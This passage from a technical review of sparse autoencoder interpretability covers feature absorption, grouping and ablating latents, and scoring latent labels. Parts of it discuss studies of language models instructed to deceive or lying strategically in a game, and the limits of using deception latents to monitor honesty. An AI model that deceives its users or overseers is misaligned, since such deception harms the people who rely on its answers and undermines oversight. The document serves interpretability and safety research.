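Ranking latents by how much they write along the probe direction, f_i (d_i · p), finds latent 1085, but the researcher has to repeat the ranking for every word, since each word may have its own absorbing latent.

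A threshold on the cosine alone works badly. Zhang and Wang's threshold of 0.7 for similar decoder directions would exclude latent 1085 and most other absorbing latents. A threshold of 0.05 would include most of them, but also about 130 of 16,384 random directions. A threshold of 0.025 would include about 1,900 of the random directions.

All of these methods need labelled examples. For a concept such as deception, the researcher has to write or collect them, and the group of latents will cover only the contexts in those examples.

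The group also depends on how the researcher trains the probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* trained logistic regression probes to separate true from false statements, using different penalties on the weights, and all of them reached at least 98% training accuracy. The 30 latents that mattered most to the probe without a penalty included 23 of the top 30 under a weak penalty, but only 4 of the top 30 under the strongest. Its main experiments used another kind of probe, which has no penalty strength to choose.

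### Five ways to choose 16 latents

The same study compared methods for choosing latents on one behaviour, Gemma 2 9B Instruct's True or False answers when it was instructed to deceive. The researchers used each method to choose 16 latents, then ablated those 16 together. The last column is the relative change in the truth probe's output.

| How the 16 latents were chosen | Answers flipped | Change in probe output |
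|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both the probe and the gradient ranking | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Decoder direction closest to the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The learned mask gives every latent a weight between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the latents' weighted contributions reproduce the probe's output, while a penalty pushes the weights towards zero. Thirty latents ended with weights above 0.5, and the researchers ablated the top 16, only three of which were also among the 16 closest to the probe direction. The mask does better because it accounts for how strongly each latent fires. However, the researchers fitted it on the full set of prompts, and their held-out test covers the second row of the table, not the mask.

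The gradient row is a poor test of attribution to the output. The researchers ranked latents by the average size of the gradient, whereas attribution multiplies the gradient by the change in activation, so a latent that barely fires can rank high.

Attribution needs prompts with known answers, but it doesn't need labels for the concept. It finds latents that affect the answer, including ones unrelated to the concept, so someone has to sort them. The SHIFT researchers did this by examining 67 latents. Attribution also finds an absorbing latent only if the prompts contain a word that activates it, and it can give two latents low scores when either one alone is enough to produce the answer.

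### Groups built from similarity between latents

Comparing latents with each other requires no labels. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, analyse three kinds of similarity. Decoder similarity is the cosine between two decoder directions. Activation similarity, or co-activation, measures whether two latents fire on the same inputs and in the same proportions:

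ρ = E[h_j h_k] / √(E[h_j²] E[h_k²])

where h_j and h_k are the latents' activations and E is the average over inputs. Causal similarity compares the changes in the output when each latent is ablated on the same input.

The researchers prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity can vary independently, even in SAEs that reconstruct perfectly. For example, two latents can have the same decoder direction but never fire together, or always fire together but have perpendicular decoder directions. They also prove that causal similarity cannot exceed activation similarity if the later layers respond in the same linear way on every input.

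Latents that never fire together have zero activation similarity and zero causal similarity, even if ablating each one on its own inputs has the same effect. In complete splitting and full absorption, the latents never fire together, so a search for latents that do will find backups but miss these cases. Decoder similarity can find split pairs such as the "definite article" and "possessive" latents. It misses latent 1085 and any pair whose decoder directions differ but have the same effect on later layers.

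Co-activation is more useful for comparing two SAEs. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model of splitting, a latent in one SAE corresponds to several in another, each covering a separate part of its inputs. The original latent's activation similarity with each part is the square root of that part's share of its squared activation. With four equal parts, each similarity is 0.5, so a researcher could start from a general latent in a narrow SAE and look for its parts in a wide one.

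By the same arithmetic, this method may miss the absorbing latents for rare words. In the toy model, where the child accompanies the parent a fifth of the time, the complete general latent would have a similarity of 0.89 with its counterpart that has an exception and 0.45 with the absorbing latent. If a word accounts for only a thousandth of the parent's occurrences, the similarity with its absorbing latent is about 0.03, which would be hard to distinguish from noise. The narrow SAE's general latent may also have exceptions of its own.

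Chanin and colleagues mention two other ways to find these latents. The first uses a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of the original, as Bussmann and colleagues did in 2024. Theirs broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E", and a researcher could collect every latent that contains the last part. The second is to look for a mismatch between encoder and decoder. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model at full absorption, the parent and child latents have a cosine of 0.71 between their decoder directions and −0.71 between their encoder rows. They caution that such a mismatch can have other causes. The decoder signal would also be much weaker for a latent like 1085.

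### Supernodes

Anthropic's researchers group latents by hand, one prompt at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to graph how the latents active on a prompt contribute to the next token. These transcoders are similar to SAEs, but they predict the outputs of a model's MLP layers, and each latent can write to several layers.

An 18-layer model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents fired on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, they mattered only because they indicated that the word starts with D, and all three promoted the same later latents. The researchers therefore treated them as one unit, which they call a supernode.

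They grouped latents that fire in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar connections in the graph, depending on the mechanism they wanted to explain. They also wanted the latents in a group to promote each other and to push later latents in the same direction. They tried clustering latents by decoder direction and by connections, but no automated method covered all the groupings they needed.

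To test a supernode, they multiplied its activations by −1 instead of setting them to zero. For a single vector, this subtracts twice the group's contribution:

a′ = a − 2 Σ_{i∈S} f_i d_i

Like the negative values in the biology experiments, this edit can cancel the output of latents outside the group, so a large effect is weak evidence that the group is complete. For each supernode, the researchers also picked the range of layers that gave the largest suppression, which favours large effects.

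A supernode chosen for one prompt may not suit others. In a prompt asking which sport Michael Jordan plays, one latent in the "Michael Jordan" supernode fired more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. The researchers kept it because it was relevant to that prompt, but ablating the supernode on other text could also affect "synergy".

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the grouping by giving descriptions of the latents to a language model, which sorts them into supernodes. The researchers call the method naive because it ignores each latent's layer and token position and the connections between latents. They nevertheless report that its groups are as interpretable as groups made by people. The method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts that asked two-step questions about capitals. For absorption, relying on descriptions is a bigger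 problem, because a language model has little reason to put a latent described as "short" in a group for words that start with S.

### Checking a group

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, checked a group of latents in several ways. They pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic by adding an unrelated latent's decoder direction while it answered a question. The model occasionally interrupted itself with words such as "wait, that's not right" and started again.

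To find latents involved in these restarts, the researchers paired the model's normal answers to 38 prompts with both the right and the wrong prompts, and looked for latents that fired differently on the two sets of pairs. Zeroing the 26 latents this identified, all together, reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, with nearly 4,900 answers in each condition. Ablating random latents did not reduce it.

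The latents were chosen and tested on the same 38 prompts, so the group might have been specific to them. On held-out prompts, ablation still cut the rate of successful corrections by 30 to 45%, from a baseline of 5.0%. In the main test, however, about three quarters of the restarts still occurred after ablation. About half of the 26 latents fired more on mismatched answers and the rest fired less, so some of their effects may have cancelled.

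The model's first attempt scored about the same with the ablation (27.4 out of 100) as without it (26.3). This is weak evidence about collateral damage, because steering had already lowered the scores from around 90. Measuring the ablation's effect on unsteered answers to unrelated questions would be a better test.

The value of a random control depends on how closely its latents match the ablated group. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) draws random sets with the same number of latents in each layer as the chosen group, all from outside its named supernodes. This controls for size and layer, but latents outside every supernode probably matter less to the answer. The activity-matched controls in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* are stricter in this respect. The number of sets matters too. Accuracy across the 20 control sets in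 that study had a standard deviation of up to 4.6 percentage points, so a single set could easily have misled the researchers.

The effect should also be measured at several group sizes, because larger groups can partly cancel their own effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, the share of flipped answers fell from 31% at 96 latents to 10% at 126.

Ablating 16 latents changed 86 of 800 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The ablation had made the model more likely to answer False, not more honest. The model had not simply broken down, since every answer was still a valid True or False and the next-token probabilities shifted only modestly, but neither measure tests its performance on other tasks.

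### What else an ablation removes

Latent 1085 represents the word "short" as well as its first letter. Ablating it removes a vector of length 5 to remove 0.6 units of S, in the units used earlier. Ablating a group of latents for the whole letter does this kind of damage to many words. In the 65k TopK SAE with about 79 absorbing latents per letter, ablating all of those for one letter would also remove much of what the model represents about words such as "home" and "hogar".

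A researcher with a probe direction p of length 1 has three options:

| Edit | New activation vector | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the latents | a − Σ_{i∈S} f_i d_i | Everything the group writes |
| Remove the shared direction from each latent | a − Σ_{i∈S} f_i (d_i · p) p | What the group writes along p |
| Remove the direction from the activation | a − (a · p) p | The whole component along p |

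The "short" experiment did not include the second edit applied to latent 1085 alone, which would remove the S component and keep the word's identity. This edit still depends on a complete group, and it leaves whatever the bias, the error term and other latents contribute along p. It can also overshoot, as ordinary ablation of latent 2108 does on the token "stal". The third edit leaves exactly zero along p and needs no group.

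The third edit also needs no SAE, so it is unclear what the SAE still adds. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, removing the whole truth direction flipped 18.1% of answers, about as many as ablating the 16 latents from the learned mask. The mask therefore recovered most of the effect of removing a direction that the researchers already had.

Ablating larger groups of latents flipped more answers than ablating the probe direction. In a separate run, for example, ablating 54 latents flipped 27% of answers. Much of what those latents write lies outside the probe direction, and some of it evidently affects the answer. It could be information about truth that the probe missed, or information about something else that the ablation destroyed. The share of flipped answers doesn't show which.

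An SAE is most useful when a researcher cannot train a suitable probe. In SHIFT's training biographies, gender and profession always agreed, so a probe trained on them could not have separated the two, but researchers separated them by reading the latents. An SAE also lets a researcher edit a concept in only some contexts, by choosing only some of the latents that write it.

A researcher without labels could use the main latent's decoder direction in place of p. This would work perfectly in the toy model, because the parent latent writes exactly the parent feature. But in Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510's direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.6 with the S probe, so the two edits would remove noticeably different things.

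### Does a group survive retraining?

Training an SAE again on the same activations, from a different random seed, gives different latents. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested whether their ablations still have the same effects. The study used two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in three settings that differed in encoder, layer or SAE width. In each setting the researchers

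1. trained five SAEs that differed only in their random seed and sampled 128 latents from each,
2. matched each sampled latent with one latent in each of the other four SAEs, using the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine between decoder directions, which gave 2,560 pairs,
3. ablated the latent and, separately, its match, and recorded the changes in the encoder's output, δ and δ′, and
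4. counted the pair as a success if Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖², summed over 500 held-out images, was at most 0.25.

The limit of 0.25 means the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the original effect. For example, a match that has the same effect at half the strength just passes.

The study also tried two alternatives to the single match. One chose up to eight latents from the other SAE, adding at each step the one that brought their total contribution closest to the original latent's. The other fitted a weighted sum of the contributions of all latents in the other SAE. The table shows how many of the 2,560 pairs passed.

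| Setting | Latents per SAE | Closest match | Up to 8 latents | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 304 (12%) | 345 (13%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,058 (41%) | 1,104 (43%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 1,795 (70%) | 1,852 (72%) |

The successes are not due to chance, since none of 4,608 pairs passed when the researchers shuffled the matches among the sampled latents. The share of pairs that passed depends only moderately on the chosen limit. It ranged from 7.5% to 61% with a limit of 0.1, and from 16% to 75% with a limit of 0.5. Width seems to matter more. In the setting the researchers used to develop the test, DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 latents, only 41% of pairs passed, compared with 70% at half the width.

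Groups of up to eight latents added at most five successes per setting. They should have repaired many failures if most came from clean splitting, where one latent in the first SAE corresponds to several in the second. In every setting, even the weighted sum succeeded for at most 11 pairs whose encoder rows or decoder directions were not similar, out of between 544 and 2,048.

A likely reason is that the SAEs divide the inputs differently. Suppose one SAE's "starts with S" latent misses "short" and another's misses "sharp". To reproduce the first latent's ablation in the second SAE, a researcher would have to ablate the second SAE's S latent and its "sharp" latent together. This would also remove the identity of "sharp" and the S information from "short", which ablating the first latent doesn't do.

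A list of latent numbers that works as a group in one SAE is therefore specific to that training run, so a researcher who switches to another SAE has to select the group again. Matching the latents one by one would probably lose many of them, and a comparison at the edited layer can show which. In the study, checking whether two latents add nearly the same vectors at that layer predicted the result of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs, without running the later layers.

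The study always started from a single latent, so it does not show that whole groups fail to carry over. Two complete groups for S could have the same joint effect even if no member of one matches a member of the other. The paper cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which subspaces, the sets of directions that several latents span together, reproduced across seeds where single latents did not. The study's results also come from image encoders, and the SAEs in the worst setting had 552 latents active on each token, compared with 59 in the Gemma Scope SAE that contains latent 1085. To test whether groups carry over in a language model, a researcher could select an S group separately in two SAEs by the same method, ablate each group on the same words, and compare the changes in the model's answers.

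## What a label on one latent can claim

The label "starts with S" on latent 6510 can make four different claims, and absorption makes only some of them false.

### Four claims in one label

- **Precision:** the latent fires only on words that start with S.
- **Recall:** the latent fires on all words that start with S.
- **Writing:** the latent adds the S direction to the activation vector.
- **Necessity:** the model needs the latent to name the first letter of S words.

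| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Latent 6510 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Text on which the latent fires | At least 68%, given its F1 of 0.81 |
| Recall | A list of S words compiled without using the latent | Fails on "short" and other words |
| Writing | The decoder direction's cosine with a probe, and the tokens it promotes | Holds in part, with a cosine of about 0.6 |
| Necessity | Ablation on each S word | Fails wherever the latent is silent |

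Absorption breaks the recall claim. It also breaks the necessity claim, because the model's output can't depend on a latent on a word where that latent is inactive. The precision and writing claims still hold. People usually check these two claims, by reading activating text and looking at promoted tokens, so a latent can look well labelled even if it is inactive on some words its label covers.

The label "short" on the absorbing latent, 1085, is a good description of when the latent fires, but it leaves out the S direction that the latent writes.

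A latent could also fire on every S word and write the S direction without being necessary, for instance if later layers compensate for its loss. Evidence about firing usually can't settle necessity, and Guo and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose the activation vectors from a set of prompts differ from one another only along certain directions. Let ζ be any vector perpendicular to those directions, and x₁ one of the observed activation vectors. Then two models whose later layers compute

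F(x) and F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

give the same output on every prompt. But if an edit shifts the activation by u, its effects in the two models differ by u · ζ. Unless u lies within the observed directions, the activations and outputs are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. In the study's test data, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so their differences covered at most ten dimensions, and steering edits lay almost entirely outside them. The limit applies only to evidence from activations and outputs. A researcher who has the model can run the ablation.

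### Whether the latent or the label is at fault

Joseph Bloom, a co-author of *A is for Absorption*, regards absorption as a measurement error of the SAE method. He thinks the work shows how SAEs obscure what a model does, not that the model itself is odd. The evidence on "short" supports him. A probe finds the S direction there, and the projection control suggests that later layers use it. If the model treats "short" like other S words but the S latent doesn't fire on it, the exception comes from the SAE. But this argument depends on the direction being present. The model represents the first letter only weakly on the Indonesian "ber" and "me" verbs, so a silent latent there may be an accurate measurement.

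A reader of the work objected that the label might be the problem instead. If a latent labeled "starts with E" means "starts with E and is not 'elephant'", the latent is consistent but its label is incomplete. The reader also found it plausible that an SAE with too few latents would give some specific concepts their own latents and leave the rest together in a general one.

The longer label correctly describes when the latent fires, so it fits the encoder. But in the toy model, the parent latent with the exception still wrote the plain parent direction, so the label without the exception fits the decoder. Using the longer label for both would wrongly imply that the latent writes something different from the ordinary S direction.

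The exceptions are also hard to predict. The spelling of "short" doesn't distinguish it from the S words that do activate latent 6510. Bloom mentions a latent for "assistance" that also fires weakly on "help" and absorbed both A and H. A complete label for the H latent would then need an exception for "help" based on the word's meaning rather than its first letter. A researcher can record such exceptions after finding them, but can't derive them from the label. The longer label is therefore little better than the short one for predicting what a latent will do on a new word.

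*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* goes further and argues that a miss exists only relative to a human parent label. The paper treats a concept as a set of inputs, so the tokens that activate a latent are a concept whether or not people have a word for it. To test how often these concepts match human ones, the researchers took the smallest latent that fires on at least 70% of a letter's tokens, for each of 26 letters in 36 SAEs. Only 5% of these 936 latents closely matched their letter. The most common result, at 55%, was a latent that fired on nearly all of the letter's tokens but on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. The latent for B, for example, also fires on "getBean" and "listBox", and the researchers say such latents represent "the letter near the start". Choosing the latent with the best F1 instead gave the same 5%.

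This is a good reason to doubt that latents have to match English labels. It explains the "short" result less well, because that ablation measures the model's answer, not agreement with a label. People supplied the task and the probe's training labels, but the model can do the task, and its answer depended on a direction that the main latent writes on other words but not on "short". The latent therefore misses "short" when judged by the model's behaviour as well as by a human category. The paper's position is much harder to argue against when there is no such behaviour to test.

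A fourth view is that perhaps no SAE contains the right units. Suvorikova and colleagues recount that Leask and colleagues (2025) matched latents across SAEs of different widths by decoder cosine and found no canonical units, meaning no single set of latents is the correct decomposition. This fits the wide variation in the first-letter results, where one SAE covers most S words with two latents and another spreads a letter over dozens. If Leask and colleagues are right, there may be no correct S latent for an SAE to miss. Each label therefore needs the SAE's name, width and L0 attached. A label can still be shown to be wrong, because all four claims can be tested within one SAE. The view also doesn't affect the S direction on "short", which a probe finds without any SAE.

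Bloom's account fits "short" best of the four. The label is more likely to be the problem when the latent fires consistently on something narrower than its description.

### Scoring labels for recall

Tian and colleagues designed their sensitivity test to tell these two faults apart. Their language model imitates a latent's activating texts without seeing any description of them, so a bad label can't cause a low score. When they added automated descriptions to the prompt in preliminary experiments, the generated texts activated the latents less often. From reading samples, they believe some descriptions were too general or imprecise.

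Wider SAEs scored lower. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the average latent fired on 92 to 94% of the new texts when the SAE had 65,000 latents, and on 85 to 87% when it had a million. At the same width, SAEs with a higher L0 scored higher. Scores also fell with width in all seven designs from the SAEBench collection, including Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption hardly worsens with width in Matryoshka SAEs, so it is probably not the only cause. The filter complicates the comparison because it removed 51% of latents at 65,000 and 79% at a million, and the remaining latents may not be equally typical of their SAEs.

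The usual interpretability score is a poor substitute for this test, since its correlation with sensitivity was only 0.24. Firing frequency was almost uncorrelated with sensitivity (−0.06). But sensitivity can miss absorption too. The language model is given only texts on which the latent fired, and nothing directs it to try "short" in particular, so a latent with a few dozen exceptions could still score close to 1.

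*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) takes texts that activate a latent in a TopK SAE and measures how often the latent still fires on a paraphrase of the same text, with a paraphrase of a different text as a control. It also compares the size of the latent's contribution on the original and on the paraphrase, which could reveal a latent that still fires but more weakly, as in partial absorption. The paper reports separately on rare latents, whereas Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired on fewer than 15 samples in 2 million tokens. A paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes the words, so this test suits a label such as "harmful requests" and would be useless for "starts with S".

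When the label is at fault, a better one can fix the problem. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a language model to write labels, gives two examples. Neuronpedia described latent 1943 as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that description never activated it. Texts written from the new label, which names the programming language Dart and specific objects in its code, activated it strongly. Latent 31936 had a label about third-person singular verbs, but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. The researchers picked these cases to show their method at its best, so they don't indicate how common such errors are. In both cases, the first label missed a simple description of the latent's behaviour, whereas no simple description fits the words on which latent 6510 does not activate.

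A label's score also depends on the sample of tokens used to test it. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, a language model wrote a rule for the B latent that had an F1 of 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The held-out sample contained equal numbers of tokens that did and did not activate the latent, which hides false positives. Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 tokens out of 100,000, and a rule accepts 90% of those and 1% of the others. In a sample of 1,000 tokens of each kind, the rule makes 10 false positives and its F1 is 0.94. On the whole vocabulary it makes 990, and its F1 falls to 0.62. The paper recommends scoring explanations on the whole vocabulary. This is possible for spelling, because a single token contains the whole property, but there is no comparable list of all the sentences that could express sarcasm.

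### Labels based on a latent's effects

All of these scores concern when a latent fires. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to label a latent by its effect on the output. One converts the latent's decoder direction directly into logits and lists the 50 tokens it raises most and the 50 it lowers most. The other sets the latent to a high value on 32 random passages and lists the tokens whose logits change most. A language model then turns the list into a label.

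They compared these labels with ordinary ones, written from activating text, in two tests:

1. For the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The label passes if the average activation is higher on the first five.
2. For the output test, the researchers amplify the latent while the model continues open-ended prompts, and do the same with two random latents. A judge model reads the label and picks the matching set of texts out of the three, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

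Ordinary labels did better on the input test and effect-based labels did better on the output test, often by wide margins of up to 15 to 30%. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall. On Gemma 2, they beat the best single method by 6 to 10% on both tests.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 Gemma Scope latents, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 latents and had no clear relation for 13. For another 23, the two labels described different parts of the latent's role. In the paper's main illustration, a latent fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". For the last 23, the effect-based label was more general than the ordinary one. An absorbing latent would show this pattern if it mostly wrote the parent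 direction. For example, it would fire on "piano" and promote words for instruments in general.

Effect-based labels therefore mainly improve the claim about what a latent writes. They might have helped with latent 6510, whose promoted tokens indicate its role more clearly than its Neuronpedia label does. But the decoder-based method was less accurate in early layers, and 6510 is in the fourth of 26 layers. Latent 1085 would probably get a label about "short" from either method, because the S direction is only a small part of what it writes.

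Neither test would reveal the exception for "short". A latent passes the input test even if it fires on only one of the five matching sentences, as long as it fires on none of the non-matching ones. The output test amplifies a latent, which shows what the latent can add to a text but not what the model would lose without it.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores latents separately on how well they capture patterns in the input and on whether they have an understandable effect on the output, and finds that few latents score high on both. Steering worked two to three times better after latents with low output scores were discarded. A researcher who picks a latent to ablate by reading the text that activates it may often pick one with little visible effect of its own.

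Labels based on a latent's effects can also help find inputs that activate latents thought to be dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma 2 latents that Neuronpedia's data listed as dead and wrote prompts using the latents' effect-based labels and token lists. The prompts activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start-of-text marker and one other token, so whether a latent appears dead can depend on which texts were sampled.

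### Labels with exceptions and labels for groups

A researcher could keep the label "starts with S" and list the exceptions, but the list might be very long. For latent 3477, the main S latent of the 4k SAE, the misses in the test set suggest about 3,400 exceptions across the whole vocabulary. A label that refers to other latents is shorter. For example, "starts with S, except where latent 2108 takes over" accounts for almost half of the exceptions. The researcher can also see from such a label which other latents to ablate, but in wider SAEs the label might have to refer to dozens of them.

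Language models may not be good at writing labels of the form "A without B" unaided. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* studied 120 pairs of latents that fired together at least five times as often as chance. A language model wrote rules for the tokens on which one latent fired and the other did not. The rules did no better than chance at recognising those tokens. They accepted 27% of the tokens they were meant to cover, and 34 to 41% of the tokens they were meant to exclude because both latents fired. Rules for the tokens on which both latents fired worked much better, with an F1 above 0.7 for 31% of pairs. Main and absorbing latents rarely fire together, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that a short description often can't capture "A without B".

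The label can instead go to a group of latents. Latents 3477 and 2108 can keep their own labels, and the pair can be labeled "starts with S". The same four claims apply to the pair, and a researcher can test them in the same ways, using joint ablation to test necessity. The pair has higher recall than 3477 alone but lower precision, because 2108 also fires on words where "st" appears later. Tian and colleagues suggest extending their sensitivity test to groups of latents that together represent a concept, which would measure a group label's recall without a list of correct answers.

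### Concepts without an answer key

A program can compile a complete answer key for first letters from the spelling, but nobody has one for deception. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports a search for deception latents in Gemma Scope SAEs while a model was clearly lying in a game. Latents with automated labels such as "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most examples. They were also inactive in selected examples of insider trading from an earlier study. Only latent 5665, labelled "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably.

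The researchers conclude that automated labels fail to capture strategic dishonesty. That describes the result fairly but leaves the cause open. The labels may be wrong, as the label for latent 1943 was. They may correctly describe latents for text about deception, which differs from a model deceiving someone. More specific latents, such as one for bluffing in games, may have absorbed the general direction. Or the model may not have represented its statements as lies. For first letters, researchers can distinguish these explanations with a probe and an ablation on the words where the latent is silent. For deception, they would first need to train a probe on examples that someone has already sorted correctly.

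Zhang and Wang point out that we can directly check whether latents match concepts only where we know the true relations, as in synthetic data. Nobody has a full list of a language model's open-ended concepts or of the latents that represent them. Automated scoring there shows only whether a description predicts when a latent fires, and the result depends on how finely the concept is defined, the test text, and the models that write and judge the description.

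Rare latents make this harder. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that fires on 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has only about a 10% chance of containing one that activates it, and a sample with none can't test the label. Adding texts on which the latent is known to fire makes it possible to measure precision. Measuring recall also requires texts that fit the label but don't activate the latent, and finding those requires an independent way to recognise the concept.

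Researchers can get partial ground truth by eliciting the behaviour on purpose. For example, *Decodability is Not Causality* uses deceptive True-or-False prompts, where the researchers knew which answers were meant to be false. With such prompts, researchers can measure a latent's recall and the effect of ablating it. But following an instruction to give false answers differs from choosing to lie to win a game, and a latent that fires on the first may not fire on the second.

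Until someone has tested the latent labelled "deception and betrayal" on a wider range of cases, its label supports only the claim that the texts that activated it most strongly seemed to be about deception and betrayal. If the latent is inactive while a model talks, that is weak evidence that the model is honest, and if ablating it doesn't make a model more honest, that is equally weak evidence that the model has no internal representation of deception.
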